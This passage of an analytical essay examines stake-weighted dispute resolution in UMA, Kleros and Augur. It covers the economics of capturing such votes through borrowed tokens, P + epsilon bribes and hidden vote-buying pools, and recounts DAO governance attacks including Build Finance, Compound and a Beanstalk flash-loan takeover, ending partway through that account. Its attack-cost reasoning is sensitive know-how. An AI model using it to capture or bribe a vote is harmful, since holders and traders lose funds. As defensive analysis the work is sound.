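# Stake-weighted dispute resolution, its capture by large holders, and what this means for disputes about AI

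## How a vote weighted by stake settles a dispute

Stake-weighted dispute resolution settles disagreements by a vote in which each voter counts in proportion to their stake, the tokens they have locked up. Voters on the losing side may forfeit some of their stake. The method developed around blockchains, shared ledgers on which programs hold money and pay it out automatically. These programs cannot check who won an election or whether a company sold an asset, so they rely on an oracle, a system that supplies information about the outside world. When people disagree about what the oracle should report, token holders decide, because the designers of these systems did not want to rely on a trusted official. DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), whose funds and rules are controlled by token votes through software, make decisions about their money in much the same way.

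Designers now propose this kind of vote, or a close variant, for disputes involving AI. One example is the Internet Court, a venue for conflicts between AI agents. Other proposals would use a similar vote to decide complaints about an AI system's behaviour or who controls a model.

### A bet on a bitcoin sale

Polymarket is a prediction market, a site where people trade claims on future events. In spring 2026 it offered a bet on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's bitcoin-holding company, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Each "Yes" share would pay $1 if the answer was yes and nothing otherwise, and "No" shares the reverse. On 1 June, the day after the deadline, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. The payout now depended on whether only the sale had to happen by the deadline or the public confirmation did too. Trading volume on the question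 had passed $60 million, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026).

Polymarket sends such questions to UMA, an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set time. Under Polymarket's documented procedure, a proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the answer is rejected. If nobody challenges the answer within two hours, it stands and the winners collect. Nearly all markets end this way. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes and 159,447 proposals in Polymarket's blockchain records, or about one dispute per hundred proposals.

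Some Polymarket markets are no longer open to all proposers, although Polymarket describes proposing as open to anyone. Since September 2025 it has been able to limit a market to approved proposers. To qualify under UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, an account needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95 percent. The list had 177 accounts in November 2025, and UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) attributes a 68 percent fall in disputes to the first month of enforcement.

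A challenger posts a bond equal to the proposer's. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger gets it back plus half of the proposer's bond, and if it fails, the challenger loses it. With bonds of $750, a challenger stands to gain $375 or lose $750, so one with no other interest in the outcome should be more than two-thirds sure before objecting. Traders who hold a position also have to consider what their shares would pay. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), one pseudonymous trader had paid around $35,000 for some 49,700 "Yes" shares in the Strategy market. Those shares would pay nearly $50,000 if the market resolved to "Yes", so a $750 bond would hardly deter the trader from challenging a "No".

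The first challenge causes a reset, in which the software opens a new request for the same question and a second proposer can try. *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a review by the security firm OpenZeppelin of new contracts linking Polymarket to UMA, describes what happens to the original request. Token holders eventually vote on it, but their answer closes only that request and does not bind the market, which follows the latest one. A reset easily clears up simple mistakes, which are common. More than half of the challenges examined in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) arose because somebody had proposed an answer before the market's specified resolution time.

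In the Strategy case, the first proposal was "No" and someone challenged it. After the reset, the second proposal was also "No", and a second challenge sent the question to UMA's token holders.

### The vote

UMA calls its voting system the Data Verification Mechanism. People first get a day or two to post evidence and argue on UMA's chat server. Voting then runs in two 24-hour phases, according to UMA's *FAQs*. In the first, every voter submits a hash, a code computed from their vote that commits them to it without revealing it. In the second, they reveal the vote, and the software checks it against the hash. If a voter doesn't reveal their vote in time, it doesn't count.

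UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* explains the theory behind the secrecy. Voters earn more by agreeing with the majority. If they cannot see one another's ballots, each has to guess how the others will vote, and the truth is the most obvious guess. Game theorists call an answer that people converge on in this way a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. UMA adds the condition that voters do not collude. Hidden ballots make copying harder, but they don't stop a large holder from announcing a choice in the chat beforehand, or a group of holders from agreeing on one.

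An answer wins if at least 5 million UMA tokens take part in the vote and holders of 65 percent of all staked tokens agree on it. Otherwise the question rolls over to the next round, and after four rolls it becomes eligible for deletion. UMA's documentation is inconsistent about the 65 percent. According to one passage, an attacker would need that share of all UMA tokens in existence, but the technical description in UMA's *DVM 2.0* applies the figure only to staked tokens. The second reading matches the voting rule and makes an attack cheaper, because unstaked tokens don't count. UMA's corruption threshold, the smallest share of the voting weight that can fix the result, is therefore 65 percent of the tokens staked at the time.

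The same rule lets anyone with a little over 35 percent of the stake keep every answer from passing by not voting, because absent tokens count against agreement. When OpenZeppelin (2022) audited the contracts before their launch, an answer needed only a quorum and more than half of the votes cast. The present rule makes it harder to force a false result but easier to cause a stalemate.

On 3 June the Strategy vote closed with about 98.6 percent of the voting power on "No".

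After each round the software settles up with the voters. Anyone who voted against the winning answer, or did not vote, suffers slashing, the loss of part of their stake:

slash = stake × number of wrong or missed votes × 0.001

The voters on the winning side divide the slashed tokens in proportion to their stakes. Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens, of which 16 million back the winning answer and 4 million back a wrong answer or are not voted. The penalty takes 4,000 tokens from that second group. A winning voter with 10,000 tokens gains 2.5, and a losing voter with the same stake loses 10. Stakers also receive newly issued tokens however they vote, lately around 17 percent of their stake a year, so one wrong vote costs about two days of that income. UMA set the penalty so that a staker who missed every vote would roughly break even over time.

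### Kleros and Augur

UMA puts each dispute to everyone who has staked. Kleros, another blockchain-based arbitration service, uses a small panel. Would-be jurors stake its token, and software selects the panel at random, with chances proportional to stake, so a large holder can get several seats in one case. The jurors review the evidence and vote. Those in the majority share the fee and take some of the minority's stake, and a party who dislikes the ruling can pay to appeal to a panel about twice as large. Random selection makes the outcome of any single case depend less closely on token holdings. Someone with 30 percent of the stake could never pass a 65 percent threshold alone, but has roughly a 22 percent chance of getting at least two of three seats. Appeals reduce the effect of chance because a larger panel tends to reflect the pool more closely.

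Augur, one of the earliest blockchain prediction markets, relies mainly on rising bonds to settle disputes. A first reporter stakes tokens on an outcome. To dispute it, challengers must put up a bond that leaves twice as much stake behind their preferred outcome as behind all the others combined. Their outcome then becomes the provisional result, which others can dispute in the same way. The bonds grow quickly, and most disputes should end when one side can't or won't post the next one. If a single bond reaches 2.5 percent of all Augur's tokens, the system forks into parallel versions, one for each possible outcome, and every holder has to choose which version to move their tokens into.

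When a token forks, the version that attracts the most tokens determines the payout, so a fork is still a vote weighted by stake. The losers keep tokens in a version that matches what they believe happened. If users follow them there, a large holder who forced through a false outcome may own most of a token that nobody wants. But a dispute over a single market then disrupts every holder of the token, including those who had never heard of it.

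### Why designers count tokens

Blockchain accounts are free to create and aren't tied to names. If each account had one vote, a single person could open ten thousand accounts and outvote everyone else. Gaining influence by posing as many participants is called a Sybil attack. Stake weighting prevents it because 10,000 tokens have the same weight in one account as they do split across a thousand. Similarly, splitting a stake does not improve the odds of selection in Kleros's lottery. Giving each person one vote would require some way to tell people apart, and whoever ran that check would be the kind of trusted official the designers wanted to avoid.

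The other argument is that a voter with stake has something to lose. UMA concedes that a slash of 0.1 percent is a weak threat and says its "real security" comes from the value of the token. The reasoning is that if voters passed a false answer, users would leave, the token would collapse, and the voters responsible would lose the most because they would hold the most tokens. Stakers must wait seven days to withdraw, so that they cannot sell before the price falls. UMA once assumed that the token would go to zero after a successful attack, but now calls this "probably not entirely true as markets are not entirely efficient".

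That concession matters most for an interested voter, one who gains or loses from the ruling apart from the reward for voting. Suppose a voter has $1 million staked and also holds shares that will pay $50,000 if the vote goes the wrong way. If the voter backs the wrong outcome and it wins, they are in the majority and are not slashed. They lose only if the ruling lowers the token's price, and they still come out ahead if it falls by less than 5 percent. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that the feared price drop has no fixed relation to what someone can earn by corrupting a particular market, and that none of the lost value goes to the people who were cheated.

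So the stake argument is sound as far as it goes, which is to voters whose main interest in the matter is their stake.

### What counts as capture

Plutocratic capture occurs when those who can afford the most voting weight use it to secure rulings that go against the rule the vote is meant to apply. A holder with two-thirds of the stake who always votes for the right answer has a worrying amount of power but has not yet captured the vote. A wrong ruling does not prove capture either, because votes also go wrong for more ordinary reasons.

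An attacker who can capture the vote in a prediction market can profit by buying shares in the losing outcome once the true outcome is clear, when those shares trade for almost nothing. The attacker then swings the vote and redeems the shares for a dollar each. The most money a false ruling could move is roughly the market's open interest, which is the value of positions still open.

Unlike capture, honest error requires no plan. Voters may misread a source or skim the rules, and they would make the same mistake if the tokens were spread evenly among them. A software exploit uses a flaw in the code, such as one that counts the same tokens twice, and a programmer can repair it. Capture happens while the code runs exactly as intended. In vote buying, somebody pays for the use of votes without buying the tokens behind them. The ruling may be just as false, but the people who sold their votes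 bear the loss when the token's price falls. Where votes can be rented, an estimate of the cost of capture based on buying tokens will be too high.

Capture is hardest to tell apart from the effects of ambiguous rules, as in the Strategy market. While it was in dispute, the analyst Eric Conner complained that "whales", meaning large holders, exploit vague wording to save their own positions. That may well happen, but in this case Polymarket had added a note to the market on 1 June: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." One trader argued that voters then had to ratify "No", however ridiculous they found it. If so, the platform's note decided the outcome, and 98.6 percent is about what one would expect if large and small voters alike were following it. Such notes are common. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications of Polymarket's rules, most of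 them issued after the oracle request had opened and before anyone had proposed an answer. The Strategy note stands out because it came after the deadline, when traders had already placed their bets.

The tally cannot settle which explanation is right. The 2022 audit called UMA's vote "the ultimate source of truth" in the protocol, and the software does treat whichever answer wins as correct. Liu and colleagues describe both UMA and Augur this way, and note that victims of a manipulated vote have no recourse based on what really happened. The normal vote can be bypassed, but only if someone outside it decides to do so. UMA has an emergency procedure for this, and the contracts that OpenZeppelin reviewed in July 2026 let a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator enter a result.

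In a captured vote, the honest minority pays the slashing penalty and the captors collect it, while the record shows that most of the stake voted correctly. The accuracy scores that qualify proposers for the whitelist presumably also measure agreement with settled outcomes, so a proposer who had anticipated a false ruling would score well. The disputed March 2025 ruling on a Ukrainian minerals deal looked like any other resolved question in UMA's ledger. To argue that it was wrong, critics had to go back to the market's rules and the news from Kyiv and Washington.

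## What formal models say about the cost of capturing a vote

Most economic models of these votes start from the condition that corrupting a vote must cost more than the attacker can gain. UMA calls these amounts the cost of corruption and the profit from corruption. According to its older documentation, anyone can corrupt a blockchain oracle "for a price", and UMA's design was meant to keep that price too high to be worth paying. Every financial contract using the oracle would report the most an attacker could make from it by dictating the oracle's answers, and UMA would add up the reports. A simple majority decided votes at the time, so the tokens taking part had to be worth more than twice the total. If the margin got thin, UMA would raise its fees and use the money to buy back and destroy tokens, which should push up the price of the rest. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) still equates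 the price of truth with the cost of corruption.

The gain is the harder of the two to measure. Open interest limits how much money a false ruling can move within one market, but people can write other contracts, or make private bets, that pay out on the same ruling. UMA's *Known Issues* calls this "parasitic usage" and concedes that it could undermine the guarantee. Gains also add up across disputes when one stake backs several markets at once. In the model of Liu and colleagues, an attacker who corrupts three such markets in the same round collects the gains from all three but can lose the stake only once.

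### How many tokens an attacker needs

Suppose honest voters have H tokens and an attacker brings x new ones to a vote with corruption threshold a. The attacker controls the result once

x / (x + H) ≥ a, or equivalently x ≥ aH / (1 − a).

If H is 20 million, an attacker needs 20 million tokens to tie at a 50 percent threshold and one more to win. At UMA's 65 percent threshold, the attacker needs 0.65 × 20 million / 0.35, or about 37.1 million tokens, which is nearly twice as many.

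This assumes the attacker's tokens come from outside the vote. If the attacker buys them from the honest voters, or pays those voters to switch, the other side loses every token the attacker gains. The total stays at 20 million, so the attacker needs only 10 million or 13 million. Bribery therefore starts with a large advantage over buying tokens on the open market.

Low turnout helps the attacker too, because H includes only the honest tokens that count under the rules. If holders of three-quarters of the honest tokens don't vote, H falls to 5 million, and the attacker needs 5 million new tokens at the lower threshold or 9.3 million at the higher one. UMA's rule avoids part of this effect because it counts absent stakers.

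Many DAOs count only the votes cast, subject to a quorum. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of all tokens vote, just enough for a quorum, and ordinary voters favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6 percent of all tokens can defeat it by voting against it. Ordinary voters cast the remaining 37.4 percent, about 24.9 for and 12.5 against, so the large holders bring the opposition to 25.1 percent.

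### What those tokens really cost

At a price of $1 per token, 37.1 million tokens would cost $37.1 million, and in practice more. Kleros points out that half of all tokens may not be for sale, and that a buyer who tries to collect them drives up the price along the way. But most of the purchase price is not lost. The attacker still owns the tokens after the vote, and the real cost is

fall in the tokens' value + losses from trading + slashing + borrowing charges.

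A successful attacker in UMA loses no tokens to slashing and receives some of those slashed from other voters. If the token then falls by a tenth, the attacker loses $3.7 million. The attacker loses the full $37.1 million only if the token becomes worthless.

Borrowing tokens costs even less. At an interest rate of 20 percent a year, borrowing 37.1 million tokens for ten days would cost about $200,000. Ten days is long enough for a UMA vote and the seven-day wait to withdraw. The borrower would usually have to post collateral but would get it back. If the token's price fell during the loan, the lender would bear the loss, because the borrower owes tokens rather than dollars.

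Flash loans reduce the cost of borrowing tokens to almost nothing. The borrower takes and repays a flash loan within a single blockchain transaction, and the whole transaction fails if the repayment does, so the loan needs no collateral. A flash loan can capture a vote only if the rules let someone borrow, vote and carry out the decision in that one transaction, as some DAOs have allowed. UMA's votes run in two 24-hour phases, which rules this out.

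A DAO that blocks flash loans can still be vulnerable to longer loans. Many DAOs use Snapshot, a voting website that often sets each person's weight by the tokens they hold when a proposal is created. A borrower could hold tokens at that moment, return them, and still vote with their weight. The borrower would then lose nothing if the vote lowered the token's price.

Vote buyers don't need to borrow. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) argue that buying votes in DAOs is legal and that the system gives people an incentive to sell them. Votes are sold on open marketplaces, and DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* lists LobbyFi and Event Horizon among the main ones. The price of a vote depends on what its owner gives up by selling it, which may have very little to do with the price of the token.

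### The P + epsilon bribe

In its simplest form, a system that pays voters for agreeing with the majority is a coordination game. Each voter receives a reward P for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. Voters who all expect each other to vote for the truth earn P by doing so, but they would earn the same by voting for a false answer if they all expected that instead. The truth therefore wins only as long as it is the Schelling point, the answer voters expect each other to choose.

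Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, showed how to exploit this in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), and credited the idea to Andrew Miller. The attacker makes a binding promise to everyone who votes for the false answer: if it loses, they will get P plus a little extra, written as the Greek letter epsilon (ε). If it wins, the attacker pays nothing, since those voters will collect the ordinary reward. With a reward of $10 and an extra $1, the payoffs are:

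| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe, majority votes true | $10 | $0 |
| No bribe, majority votes false | $0 | $10 |
| Bribe on offer, majority votes true | $10 | $11 |
| Bribe on offer, majority votes false | $0 | $10 |

Once the bribe is on offer, voting for the false answer pays more whatever the majority does. Voters who care only about money all choose it, it wins, and the attacker owes nothing. Even voters who are convinced that the attack will fail have a reason to choose the false answer, because they would get $11 if it failed.

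The attacker does need enough money to make the promise believable. With 1,000 equal voters, a failed attack costs the most when 499 take the bribe, and the attacker then owes them $5,489. A smart contract could hold that sum during the vote and return it afterwards.

Buterin's argument assumes that altruists don't dominate the vote. He also showed that bitcoin mining, in which miners are rewarded only if they build on the winning version of the ledger, is open to the same bribe but had survived anyway. He thought voting schemes might likewise "end up working in practice" without being sound in theory.

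One defence is to make voters post a deposit that they lose if they vote with the minority, an idea Buterin attributes to Paul Sztorc. The promised bribe then has to cover the deposit as well as the reward. The attack still costs nothing if it succeeds, but fewer people can afford to promise that much.

UMA's slashing works as a deposit of this kind, though a tiny one. Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens and the true answer just reaches 65 percent. A voter with 10,000 tokens who backs the false answer loses 10 tokens and misses a gain of about 5.4, so a bribe of slightly more than 15.4 tokens would leave the voter better off. At that rate, bribing the holders of 13 million tokens, enough to pass the false answer, would cost about 20,000 tokens. This estimate assumes an ordinary bribe, paid to everyone whether or not the attack works. The real cost would be higher, since some stakers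 are honest, would not trust the briber or would never hear of the offer. But it would have to be 650 times the estimate to match the value of the tokens whose votes the attacker is buying.

Buterin also considered letting each round of voters decide who deserved a reward in the previous round. An attacker would then have to corrupt every later round too. But one corrupt round in the far future can defeat the scheme. If voters expect the attacker to pay real bribes in that round, those in the round before it have a reason to side with the attacker, and so on back to the present.

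Voters could try to make the attacker pay by coordinating to split their votes, with 51 percent for the true answer and 49 percent for the false one. The true answer would win, and the attacker would have to pay the 49 percent. This split earns the voters the most as a group, but each voter in the 51 percent would earn more by switching. If they all reason this way, the false answer wins. Buterin called this approach counter-coordination. He did not rule out that someone would find a version that works, but warned against relying on it.

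*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that people who would lose money if the false answer won can offer a P + epsilon bribe of their own. Either side can then raise its offer. The winner pays nothing, but the loser may owe money to almost half of the voters, so an attacker who can't tell how rich the other side is takes a serious risk. A commenter compared this to the takeover fight between Unocal and Mesa Petroleum, in which both sides made shareholders offers with this structure.

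This defence works only if the victim has money and is paying attention. In a prediction market, the losses may fall on hundreds of small traders, none of whom has enough at stake to fund a rival bribe for the benefit of the rest. Buterin had noticed the same problem in mining, where an attacker could spread the damage over so many victims that nobody had a strong reason to fight back.

Kleros relies on appeals, each of which doubles the number of jurors and adds one. A panel that starts with three jurors reaches 511 after seven appeals, so a briber who needs a majority has to win over two jurors at first and 256 at the end. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a similar court for the Solana blockchain, says the cost of bribery grows exponentially. However, the honest side's appeal fees grow at the same rate, and with a P + epsilon bribe the attacker again only has to be able to pay the growing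 sum, and doesn't spend it if the attack succeeds.

The way Kleros divides its rewards may help more, because the final ruling decides who on each earlier panel gets paid. If six jurors on a panel of seven take a bribe and an appeal later reverses them, the one who refused receives all seven fees and the six forfeited stakes. So the more jurors the attacker bribes, the more a juror can gain by refusing, provided that jurors expect an honest panel to make the final ruling. Even jurors who take a P + epsilon bribe have a reason to want an appeal, because the bribe pays out only if the attacker eventually loses.

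### Secret pools of bought votes

Buying votes in an ordinary election is difficult because it is usually a crime, a secret ballot lets sellers take the money and vote as they like, and buyers may not pay. In *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Hacking Distributed, 2018), Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels of Cornell explained how blockchains remove most of these obstacles. A program can check the vote and release the payment, so neither side has to trust the other.

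One vote-buying program was written for CarbonVote, an Ethereum poll that counted votes by holdings of ether, the network's currency. Holders lock their ether in the program, which votes "yes" with all of it and returns it after the poll with a share of the bribe money. Anyone can add to the bribe fund. Its weakness is that the whole operation is public, so observers can see how many votes it bought.

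A dark DAO hides vote buying. The original design uses trusted hardware, a kind of chip that can prove remotely which program it is running. The seller installs a wallet on the chip that works normally except that it votes as the buyers choose. The buyers can set the dark DAO to act only once it has gathered enough tokens. If it never does, outsiders need not learn of the attempt. People who never vote are good recruits because they give up nothing they were using.

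In 2023 Austgen and colleagues built what they describe as the first practical version. It targets Snapshot, where people can often change their vote until the poll closes, so a seller could vote as agreed, show proof and then switch. To prevent this, their system generates the seller's cryptographic key inside the trusted hardware. The seller can still use the key to spend money or vote on other matters, but not to sign anything about the proposal on which they sold their vote. Setting up an account, joining a pool and collecting a bribe cost the seller about a third of a cent in fees. The buyer's programs cost about two cents to install.

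Hidden ballots like UMA's don't prevent this. A voter can privately show the buyer the vote and the random number behind the published hash, and everyone can see the vote once the reveal phase begins anyway. Kleros notes a more basic difficulty. Voters receive different payments depending on how they voted, so the payments would reveal their votes even if the ballots stayed secret forever. It is hard to reward people for voting correctly without also giving them proof of their vote that they can show to a briber.

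The P + epsilon bribe works on people who vote to earn the reward. Austgen and colleagues also describe a "pivotal" bribe that works on voters who care about the outcome. The briber offers everyone a tiny sum to vote "no", plus full compensation for the bad result if their own vote decides it. Each voter is better off accepting. If they all accept, "no" wins by a landslide, so no single vote is decisive and the briber owes only the tiny sums. For 10,000 voters at one cent each, that is $100. The hard part is reaching all those voters and convincing them that the offer is real, and a dark DAO helps with both.

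Austgen and colleagues did not think dark DAOs were a threat in 2023, because a few holders dominated most DAOs and a briber could approach them directly. If tokens were spread more widely, a briber would have to recruit more people but could pay less for the same number of tokens, because a small holder's vote is less likely to change the result. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, reaches a similar conclusion about miners. An earlier bound on the cost of bribing miners was based on what each would lose from a successful attack. Newman shows that an attacker can structure the attack so that each miner's choice hardly affects the chance of success, while most of the damage falls on others. Spreading tokens widely therefore protects against a single rich holder but can make bribery cheaper.

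### Do more voters make a better judge?

The usual argument for asking many people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If five such voters are each right 70 percent of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 30.9 percent, exactly four 36.0 percent, and all five 16.8 percent, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time.

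This assumes equal votes. If one of the five holds 51 percent of the tokens, that person alone decides the result, and accuracy drops back to 70 percent. Less extreme inequality also lowers accuracy. If one voter has 40 percent of the weight and the others have 15 percent each, the large holder needs just one ally to win, while the others must all agree to overrule them. The group is then right about 77 percent of the time.

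Unequal weights can improve decisions when more accurate voters get more weight. The best weight for an independent voter who is right with probability p is proportional to log(p / (1 − p)), so someone who is right 95 percent of the time should count about three and a half times as much as someone who is right 70 percent of the time. Weighting by stake would achieve this if richer voters were better informed to roughly the degree this formula requires. Slashing should help a little, but at 0.1 percent per vote it would take a very long time to matter.

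A high threshold makes wrong decisions less likely but leaves more cases undecided. With five equal voters, a 65 percent rule requires four votes. The group then reaches the right answer 53 percent of the time and the wrong one 3 percent of the time, and fails to decide in the remaining 44 percent of cases. UMA's threshold involves a similar trade-off between error and delay.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose that half the time all five voters rely on the same news report and are right or wrong together, and otherwise they judge separately. The majority's accuracy then falls from 84 to 77 percent. Under the same conditions, even a million voters would be right only 85 percent of the time.

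Voters in these systems have particular reasons to make the same mistakes. They read the same evidence and arguments in the same chat, and they are paid to predict one another's votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that voters may be afraid to back the truth when large holders visibly support a wrong answer early. If 500 accounts all follow one large holder, their combined vote is only as accurate as that holder's.

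Condorcet's result also reverses when people are more likely to be wrong than right. If misleading wording means that each of the five voters is right only 30 percent of the time, the majority is right 16 percent of the time. The theorem gives no protection against voters who gain from a wrong result, since they may know the true answer and vote against it.

### Would holders damage their own token?

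UMA and others rely most on the defence that voters own the token and so won't want to ruin it. UMA's own model of bribery shows why this argument fails for small holders. In the model, each token is worth 1 if the system stays honest and 0 if it is corrupted. A voter who takes the bribe gets x. A voter who refuses gets a share of the reward r, equal to r/p when a fraction p of voters are honest and the truth wins.

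| | Takes the bribe | Refuses the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| False answer wins | x | 0 |
| True answer wins | 1 + x | 1 + r/p |

Holders keep the token's value if the truth wins and lose it otherwise, however they vote. A small voter can't change the outcome, so only the bribe and the reward affect their decision. At the tipping point, half the voters are honest and a bribe of slightly more than 2r is enough, even though the model assumes that a successful attack makes the token worthless. Each holder does better by accepting the bribe, although all of them would be better off if everyone refused.

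UMA replies that holders could vote to raise the reward whenever somebody offered a bribe, and that knowing this would deter attackers. This defense might work against a public offer made well in advance, but it is less convincing against a secret bribe pool or an offer made halfway through a 24-hour voting phase. It also requires the holders receiving the bribes to approve the higher reward.

For a large holder the argument is much better, because their vote can decide the outcome and they bear a large part of the loss. Let V be the value of all staked tokens, d the fraction by which a false ruling would reduce it, and G the attacker's gain. An attacker who owns just enough to pass the threshold a loses aVd, so the attack fails to pay when

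V > G / (a × d).

With a 50 percent threshold and a total collapse in the token price, this gives UMA's old rule that the tokens must be worth twice the gain. If the price falls by only 10 percent, they must be worth twenty times the gain, or about fifteen times with a 65 percent threshold. So if the price doesn't collapse completely, the old rule is too weak, possibly by a factor of ten or more.

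The deterrent is strongest when the prize is small and the theft is obvious. OpenZeppelin (2023) found that after a dispute had begun, UMA's voters could change how much of a bond the software destroys, and so take money from the person who had posted it. UMA decided not to fix this, arguing that the damage to its reputation would destroy the project and cost more than the voters could take. That is surely right for one bond, since nobody with millions of dollars in tokens would risk them for a few hundred dollars.

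The deterrent effect of a fall in the token's price weakens as the outside gain, G, grows, and G can include things that never appear on a blockchain, such as a private bet or the political value of an official-looking answer. The price may also not fall when a question is ambiguous, because users may disagree about whether the ruling was false and traders may have no particular reason to sell. Even if the price does fall, someone who borrowed tokens or bought votes doesn't bear the loss.

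Some attackers would welcome a fall in the token's price. A trader can short a token, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later at a lower price. Someone whose short position is larger than their stake profits when the token falls, so the supposed penalty adds to their gain from the attack. Austgen and colleagues describe a dark DAO whose members would together short an asset, vote to harm it and share the proceeds. The market for a small token may be too thin to short on that scale, which gives some protection. But *SoK* points out that if an attack does depress the price, the next one becomes cheaper, and a spiral could follow.

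A bond that a dishonest voter forfeits doesn't depend on how the market reacts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic systems for AI agents, calculates the bond needed when a randomly chosen committee decides whether to release a payment. If a false approval is worth g, requires t votes and is punished with probability q, each member's bond must exceed g / (tq). For a $900 payment that two members must approve, with a 50 percent chance of punishment, each bond must exceed $900. But punishment requires someone to establish that the approval was false. If the vote itself defines the truth, a successful attacker is never punished, so q is zero and no bond is large enough. Liu and colleagues therefore combine their stake requirement with a reviewer outside the vote.

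## Documented attacks on DAO votes

DAO votes are a good real-world test of these models because they directly control large sums of money. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch et al., 2024) catalogues 28 incidents up to March 2024. In 14 of them, the attackers relied on tokens they had bought, borrowed or already held.

A proposal to a DAO usually includes the code that will carry it out, which may pay out the treasury, create new tokens or change who controls the DAO. Anyone with enough tokens can submit a proposal. Voting typically lasts a few days, and the proposal passes if it wins a majority and reaches a quorum, a minimum number of votes. Often only delegated tokens count, meaning those whose owners have assigned the voting power to an address, possibly their own. If the proposal passes, in many DAOs the software runs the code automatically, sometimes after a waiting period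 called a timelock.

### Votes bought on the market

Build Finance was a small DAO that funded new crypto projects. On 9 February 2022, someone using a wallet named Suho.eth proposed giving that wallet the power to mint, or create, the DAO's BUILD tokens. The proposal failed after a moderator urged members on the project's Discord server to vote against it, according to The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022). The attacker moved the tokens to another wallet and tried again the next day. This time nobody warned members, and the proposal passed. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *BuildFinance DAO project treasury drained after "hostile takeover"* adds that the attacker had disabled Discord features that would have alerted more members.

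The attacker had bought at least some of the tokens on exchanges. Winning the vote gave the attacker control of the treasury and the power to mint BUILD. The security firm Beosin (2022) traced three transactions that created more than a billion new tokens, which the attacker used to empty the pools where people traded BUILD for other currencies. The losses came to about $470,000. When the project announced the losses on 14 February, the attacker still had full control.

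Members of the DAO for Synthetify, a project on the Solana blockchain, were even less attentive. In 2023 someone bought more of its tokens than the three largest holders had, then filed over 20 meaningless proposals in two months to see whether anyone would react. Nobody else voted on any of them. The buyer then slipped in a proposal with code to withdraw the DAO's money. *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms* (Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello, 2026) puts the loss at about $230,000.

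Compound, a large lending platform with active voters and paid security advisers, was a much harder target. In May 2024 a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked its DAO to invest 92,000 of its COMP tokens in goldCOMP, a vault the group had designed. The proposal didn't reach the quorum, and a second attempt in mid-July lost. Proposal 289, which went to a vote on 25 July, raised the amount to 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million and roughly 5 percent of all COMP in existence.

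The proposal passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, or 51.8 percent. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, identified 29 wallets behind the campaign. The wallets had received 563,790 COMP from four exchanges over four months and had borrowed another 118,089 through Compound itself. This total is 312 tokens short of the vote in favour, so hardly anyone else seems to have supported the proposal.

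The group cast more than four-fifths of its votes on Compound's Proposal 289 in the last 34 minutes of voting. Opponents had guessed that it held about 325,000 tokens, less than half the real number, and had no time to respond. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, by alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, argues that the second proposal was bait, meant to show how many opposing votes the DAO could gather. Pahari and colleagues think the earlier defeats made opponents complacent. They report that fewer votes went against each new proposal, but *Anatomy and antidote* counts 50,000 more votes against Proposal 289 than against the one before it.

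Humpy denied attacking anything and described the plan as an ordinary investment, with a trust arrangement to restrict what the group could do with the money. This defence is sound under Compound's rules, which let anyone buy tokens and vote with them and did not prohibit voting late. Even Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, a hostile account, describes the proposal as "technically within the bounds" of the rules. The trust arrangement is less convincing, because alextnetto.eth and colleagues found that the DAO would get its tokens back only if the group's own wallet allowed it. The group could also choose who voted with the tokens in the vault, which would have raised its share of all COMP from 6 to 11 percent, enough to threaten most later votes.

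The two sides settled before any money moved. On 29 July Compound's head of business development proposed paying 30 percent of the platform's current and future reserves to people who staked COMP. Humpy had requested this in exchange for cancelling Proposal 289, according to Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*. The group gave up the $24 million for a promise of income that it would share with other stakers. Humpy had reached a similar truce in 2022 with Balancer, an exchange where Humpy had been voting to direct token rewards to favoured pools.

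The case is also a rough test of the idea that holders won't damage their own token. COMP fell by 6.7 percent after the vote, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024). The tokens the group had moved off exchanges were worth about $27 million, so the fall cost it less than $2 million on paper, a weak deterrent when it stood to gain control of $24 million.

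### Votes borrowed for one transaction

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a value of one dollar. People who deposited assets with it received voting weight in return. On 17 April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan to take it over:

1. The day before, the attacker had submitted proposals that appeared to donate money to Ukraine. The code would actually hand over Beanstalk's assets.
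2. On the 17th the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion.
3. The attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk and immediately received voting weight for it.
4. With that weight, the attacker's side had the two-thirds majority needed for emergency action.
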